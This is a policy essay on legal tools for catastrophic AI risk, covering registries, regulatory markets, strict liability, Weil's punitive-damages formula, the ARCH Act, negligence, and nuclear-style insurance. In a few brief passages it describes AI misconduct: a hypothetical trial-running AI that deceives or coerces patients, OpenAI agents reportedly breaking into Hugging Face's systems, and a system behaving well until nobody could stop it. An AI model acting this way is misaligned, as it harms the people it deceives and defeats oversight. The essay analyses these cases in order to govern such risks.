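The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed starting with registration. In 2023 she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models, through which developers would give the government basic information about what they had built. Officials would learn how many powerful models exist, who controls them and whom to call if one causes problems, without anyone having to predict a particular disaster. Registration also costs little, which answers part of Dickinson's worry about new companies. New York's register will collect information about developers, so it only partly implements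 the proposal.

Hadfield's other proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise them and withdraw the licence of any that failed. The independent organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have a similar role and could pay specialists more than a government agency can.

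Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, much as investment banks before 2008 paid the agencies that rated their securities. The government could quickly identify a lax regulator from its results if the harm were common, but it might not be able to when the harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a strict regulator allows a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a lax one allows 1 per cent. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lax one has about a 90 per cent chance. The government could not tell them apart by their records, so it would have to test them directly, for instance by giving them models with known flaws and checking whether they found the flaws.

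*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific the law should be. A principle might require developers not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, while a rule might require a particular test with a particular pass mark. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but a developer can satisfy a badly chosen rule without making its model safer. The paper recommends that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up expertise. The law can become more specific as it becomes clearer which precautions work.

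SB 1047 came closer to this approach than SB 53 does. It combined the principle of reasonable care with audits and a board that would have developed expertise. SB 53 lets each developer write its own rules under general headings, but gives the state little ability to judge the quality of those rules. The published frameworks and incident reports could still help a later regulator see which practices are common and which failed.

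The SAFE AI Act would give the government far more of the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues consider essential, but it would need many skilled evaluators, whom AI companies are competing to hire. This makes the 18-month delay more understandable. Congress could still shorten the most dangerous part of the delay by funding the agency immediately and sending evaluators into the companies before the standards are ready. The evaluators would then have some experience with the models when they write the standards.

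## Strict liability and insurance for AI catastrophes

The preventive duties in California, New York and the EU require someone to work out in advance what AI developers should do. Liability leaves that to the developers and makes them pay if people get hurt. Suppose a fault in a company's software has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage, and the company could fix it for $1 million. If a court would make the company pay for the damage, leaving the fault alone has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company should fix it. This works even if no regulator knows about the fault.

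AI developers already face such claims. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists about a dozen lawsuits, most over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or reinforced a user's delusions. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle five such cases.

### The judgment-proof problem

Damages deter a company much less when the harm could exceed everything it owns. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to pay $100 million for a safeguard that removed the danger completely, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected harm.

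The company also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the compensation would bankrupt it either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people.

Losses on this scale have happened. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus.

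Courts may also hold back from imposing such large sums. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider such liability unfair or bad for society. Victims may not know which AI system was involved, and damage to elections or public debate rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

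### Weil's remedy

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed the best-known answer to the judgment-proof problem. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using lawsuits over smaller accidents to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens.

Weil would begin with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence law, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. That may be impossible if nobody knows how to make the system safe. US courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could add developing AI systems that people cannot predict or control.

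Strict liability alone would leave the company in the example with an expected cost of $50 million. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, in cases that reveal a danger too large for anyone to insure. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, his explanation of the method, describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. They sue, and their case shows that a system its developer thought was safe will deceive people to finish a task.

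In the trillion-dollar example, the company's incentive falls short by $950 million ($1 billion minus $50 million). If a revealing case like this has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, punitive damages of $19 billion would make up the shortfall, because 5 per cent of $19 billion is $950 million. The company would then have reason to pay for the $100 million safeguard.

Weil gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages:

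S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could be made to pay for. CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensation the company could expect to owe. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure for all injuries the system might cause. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent.

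The result depends heavily on how a court reads CT. Suppose the patients' injuries come to $10 million. Before release, a 5 per cent chance of that loss had an expected value of $0.5 million, so CP / CT is 20 and the punitive damages are $19 billion. But Weil also describes CT as mostly a count of the harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $10 million and the punitive damages only $950 million. With a 5 per cent chance of paying this, the company's extra expected cost would be less than $50 million. The formula therefore needs CT to be the expected value at the time of release.

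### What the sum assumes

The remedy assumes above all that small failures come before large ones. A system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give no such warning. If the revealing case had only a 1 per cent chance, the award would have to be $95 billion, more than the company owns. In this example, the method works fully only if a revealing case is at least about 2 per cent likely, or about twenty times as likely as the catastrophe. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that the framework would not work very well if companies expected few such warnings.

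Small failures must also resemble the large ones. A company that faces a $19 billion award for a deceptive drug trial has a strong incentive to prevent such trials, but it might do so by forbidding its AI system to contact patients, which would leave the system's tendency to deceive people unchanged. Weil recognises this danger and wants courts to give heavy weight to how closely the injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. This is right in principle, but courts would need good evidence of how a catastrophe might happen to measure that link.

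The court must also estimate the catastrophic risk. Weil suggests that experts test the model for particular routes to disaster. They would estimate the chance that the model could follow a route, then the chance that it would do so if able. If these are 10 per cent and 1 per cent, and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, that route adds $1 billion to the expected harm. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum, since the experts may have missed some routes. The experts must use only what the company knew or should have known at release, so the accident does not raise the estimate.

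If experts put the chance at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the award would be about $19 million instead of $19 billion. Weil replies, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that every policy for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is. This is true, but a legislature can require developers to monitor their tests if it thinks the risk is above some modest level, whereas a jury has to decide on a specific dollar amount.

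There are legal obstacles too. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow it. Legislation would also let companies know their potential liability before the first accident. But in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and a state statute could not override the Constitution. In the drug-trial example, punitive damages would be 1,900 times the compensation.

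Someone must also bring the case. Hugging Face did not sue after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, although the break-in is close to the kind of warning Weil has in mind. A possible multibillion-dollar award would make suing much more attractive, but it would also give the developer a strong reason to offer a large private settlement before a court could examine the risk.

### The ARCH Act

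In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the companies have access to the evidence about design and training.

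Harm counts as catastrophic if an AI model causes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Under the ARCH Act, deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or accumulate over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Property damage also accumulates over 12 months. Unconnected break-ins that would not count under California's single-incident rule could therefore add up to a catastrophe under the Act.

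The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a figure each state could change. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of thought, such as language and planning, and to cause catastrophic harm. After a disaster, a victim could easily show that the model was capable of such harm by pointing to the disaster itself. Tools built for a single task are exempt, so the bill probably excludes many specialised biological models.

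Several developers may have contributed to one model, for instance if one trained it and another extended its abilities. The bill makes all the frontier developers among them jointly liable, so victims can collect full damages from whichever can pay. That company can then recover part from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill exempts universities and businesses that merely use, resell or host the model, though other laws could still make them liable.

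A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or modified version causes within five years. This gives the developer a reason to consider misuse before releasing weights it cannot recall. But copies will still exist after the liability period ends, when better tools may make them more dangerous.

The bill would also stop a developer from using contracts or terms of service to make its customers cover its liability, force victims into private arbitration or limit what it owes. The developer could not argue in its defence that the AI acted on its own, which California law already rules out in civil cases.

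### What the ARCH Act leaves out

The ARCH Act does little about the judgment-proof problem because it requires no insurance and no punitive damages for near misses. A sole developer with $50 billion would still face an expected cost of $50 million for the trillion-dollar risk. Joint liability adds the assets of other companies in the chain, but Weil estimates that this kind of rule increases the most that could be paid by less than a factor of ten. The bill also applies only to catastrophic harm, so it would not help the drug-trial patients whose lawsuit Weil's method depends on.

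Harm spread across many developers can also stay below the thresholds. If ten developers' models each contribute to 40 deaths in a year, 400 people die but no developer reaches 100. Slow harm can stay below them too, because a single company's models could cause 60 deaths a year for twenty years without passing the threshold. As under California's law, the gradual loss of human influence would not count. A market crash is harder to classify, since the bill's definition of critical infrastructure includes assets whose disruption would badly damage economic stability.

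The bill may also cover too much. California's definition is limited to weapons, serious crimes and loss of control, but the ARCH Act has no such limit. Suppose hundreds of millions of people ask a model for medical advice, and its answers save 10,000 lives in a year but contribute to 150 deaths. The developer would be strictly liable for a "catastrophe", and the lives saved would not count in its favour. The legislature could fix this by counting only deaths from the kinds of danger it has in mind.

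### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks strict liability could discourage useful work and might make companies less careful about the worst disasters. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence law, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, and so of avoiding bankruptcy.

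Ramakrishnan gives a more detailed example in which a company worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's total expected cost under strict liability | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 per cent | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 per cent | $60 million | $2,010 million |
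| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 per cent | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 per cent | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme because it costs the least. If the advanced programme counted as reasonable care and shielded the company from paying damages, the company would choose that one instead, since it would cost $50 million rather than the $60 million for the basic programme. A negligence rule therefore works better in this case.

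Ramakrishnan claims that negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but the figures do not support this. If a court required that programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Negligence law reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not eliminate it, because a company still has no financial reason to spend more than it stands to lose.

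Negligence also lets a court consider the benefits of a release. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help criminals break in, but it can also help thousands of organisations repair their systems. The developer receives only part of that benefit, so if it had to pay for every break-in, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm.

Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing an AI model with such dangers can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A jury could apply the same reasoning to a model. This answers Weil's legal argument well, though a judge might be more reluctant to tell a company that it should not have released its main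 product.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. First, if an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, a jury could infer, without other evidence, that its developer was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it was careful, as would the proposed criminal offence of failing to prevent AI harm. Second, courts would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries. At present, a consumer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer.

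These changes would not solve the more basic problem that a company investigating a danger creates evidence against itself. The EU's duties have the same problem. A company facing ruinous claims might also gamble, for example by rushing out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or do not hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors who had not arranged outside audits could have to pay with their own money.

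Ramakrishnan doubts that even this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 they were starting to appear.

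### Making the industry share the bill

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed enlarging the pool of money for compensation. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. US states use a similar arrangement for insurers, in which competitors help pay an insurer's customers when it fails.

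Suppose there are five developers with $50 billion each. Together they could pay $250 billion of a $1 trillion loss, so the industry would face an expected cost of $250 million, a quarter of the true figure. The company that creates the risk still has only $50 million at stake, but its four rivals together have another $200 million. The rivals therefore have reason to demand better safeguards from it, and to share safety tools they might otherwise keep to themselves. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers can agree on such measures.

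Strict liability and insurance are a promising way to address the competitive pressure that leads companies to neglect safety. Nuclear power provides some evidence for this. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they knew another accident anywhere could ruin them all. But reactors of similar design have few commercial secrets, whereas an AI company would be reluctant to let a rival inspect its newest model.

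Companies might also take less care if others would help pay for their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. He also proposes that riskier companies contribute more, with risk estimated from their computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure how big a company is, so two equally large developers would owe the same even if only one monitored its tests. The formula would need to include inspection results or safety records to reward caution.

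The money to compensate victims may also be gone when they need it. An AI catastrophe would probably cause investors to sell shares in every AI company, and governments might shut down similar models. Companies worth a combined $250 billion could lose much of that value within days. Collecting contributions in advance would help, as the United States does for its bank deposit insurance fund.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

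In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires two layers of coverage. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, whichever plant failed. With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

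Victims benefit because the money is available quickly and, after a major accident, operators must give up most of their legal defences. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and costs after Three Mile Island, well within their own layer, so no accident has yet drawn on the shared layer. A severe accident could exhaust it. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, although this includes dismantling the plant.

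Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. They still see Price-Anderson as a useful model for AI, because companies might accept strict safety standards and certification in return for a cap. That exchange could be reasonable, but only if the standards are good. If each AI developer's liability were capped at $5 billion, a company with $50 billion could be made to pay only a tenth of what it could now for a catastrophe. Nuclear operators need a licence from a regulator with inspectors at every plant, so their safety depends much less on the fear of having to pay damages.

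### Why insurers avoid long-term risks

Weil also wants legislators to require AI companies to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company could train or release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. This would give a cautious insurer a say in the decision, which is useful when a company's leaders underestimate the danger.

*Mitigation of Long-Term Risks and the Role of Insurance* (He and Faure, 2023) explains how insurers can make their customers safer by charging less to those who reduce their risk and leaving part of each loss for the customer to pay. But insurers have to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. They can do this for car accidents because there are millions of them. AI catastrophes have no loss history, and forecasts of average losses become less reliable the further ahead insurers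 look.

Insurers also rely on their customers' losses not all happening at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $120 million. If they all use the same AI model and the same flaw would cause all their losses, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. The average payout is the same, but the insurer must keep far more money in reserve. He and Faure note that accounting rules, taxes and the risk of a takeover all discourage insurers from holding such large reserves.

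Annual policies make long-term cover less dependable. *Single-Year and Multi-year Insurance Policies in a Competitive Market* points out that insurers can cancel them. An insurer could therefore withdraw as soon as the danger became clear. It also has little reason to reward a precaution whose benefits will arrive in twenty years, when the customer may have moved to a competitor. Long-delayed claims are especially hard to price because courts might by then apply stricter standards to old conduct.

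France's financial regulator found, for example, that 93.3 per cent of insurance policies did not cover the coronavirus pandemic. Customers were partly responsible for such gaps, because in 2018 the insurer Munich Re had helped develop a policy for losses from epidemics, and nobody bought it.

He and Faure still think that many long-term risks are insurable under the right conditions. Insurers can buy insurance of their own, sell bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs, or collect extra premiums after a large loss. Governments can cover the remaining losses, though people may stop buying insurance if they expect government aid. These methods have worked best for floods and earthquakes, whose frequency scientists can estimate at least roughly.

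### What insurers offered and excluded for AI

Since 2025, some insurers have begun to sell policies for ordinary AI failures. One policy, from the start-up Armilla and backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, pays when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. Meanwhile, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

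In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells data for pricing AI risks, so she benefits if insurers agree that they lack such data, but the trade press reports the same trend.

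Many insurance policies do not mention AI. This omission could lead to disputes over claims, according to a warning reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A broad exclusion could be just as confusing because so many products now contain some AI. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, called for more careful wording for this reason in October (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

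These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Those businesses may demand that developers promise to cover their losses, which would move some of the risk back to the companies best able to reduce it. Anthropic has already made some promises of this kind without an upper limit, according to its filing for a stock-market listing. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports the company's warning in the same filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is far smaller than the losses a catastrophe could cause.

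Compulsory insurance would therefore be difficult to introduce now. If a state required cover for the whole trillion-dollar loss, no developer could buy it, and the rule would amount to a ban. Developers might find $2 billion of cover, but the insurer would have no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. At a 1-in-1,000 risk, its expected payment would be $2 million, whether the disaster cost $2 billion or $1 trillion. The insurer might still insist on sensible precautions, especially those that also prevent small accidents.

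*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the shortage of insurance mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and proposes four government interventions to build a stronger market. A stronger market would help hospitals and small businesses insure against ordinary AI failures and give insurers the records they need to price them. But years of claims over bad advice would do little to help insurers estimate the chance of losing control of a model.

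### Chilling useful work and paying the dead

The concern that liability will deter useful work is strongest when most of the benefit goes to the public. Suppose releasing a model would produce $10 billion in benefits, including $1 billion for its developer, and $2 billion in expected harm. Society would have an expected gain of $8 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and would cancel the release.

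Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. In this example a subsidy of a little over $1 billion would be enough. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create subsidies precise enough to do this, and thinks courts should not assume they exist. Ramakrishnan is probably right about legislatures. But the objection is weaker when a law covers only catastrophes, because most useful products have very little chance of causing one. It is also weaker when a company can remove most of the danger cheaply, since liability would then lead it to fix the model and release it.

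The other objection is that money cannot compensate the dead. Relatives can sue after an ordinary accident, and the prospect of paying them still deters carelessness, but human extinction would leave nobody to bring a case and no court to hear it. Weil accepts this, so he proposes punitive damages that apply before the disaster. These depend on a warning, however, and he has said it is unclear whether any politically realistic policy would do much about dangers that come without one.

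A government could avoid the need for a warning by charging the developer a fee before release. In the trillion-dollar example, a fee of $950 million would restore the missing incentive if it fell as the developer made the model safer. Nobody would have to be hurt first, and the company could not escape it by going bankrupt. But officials would have to estimate each new model's risk before it had caused any harm, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.
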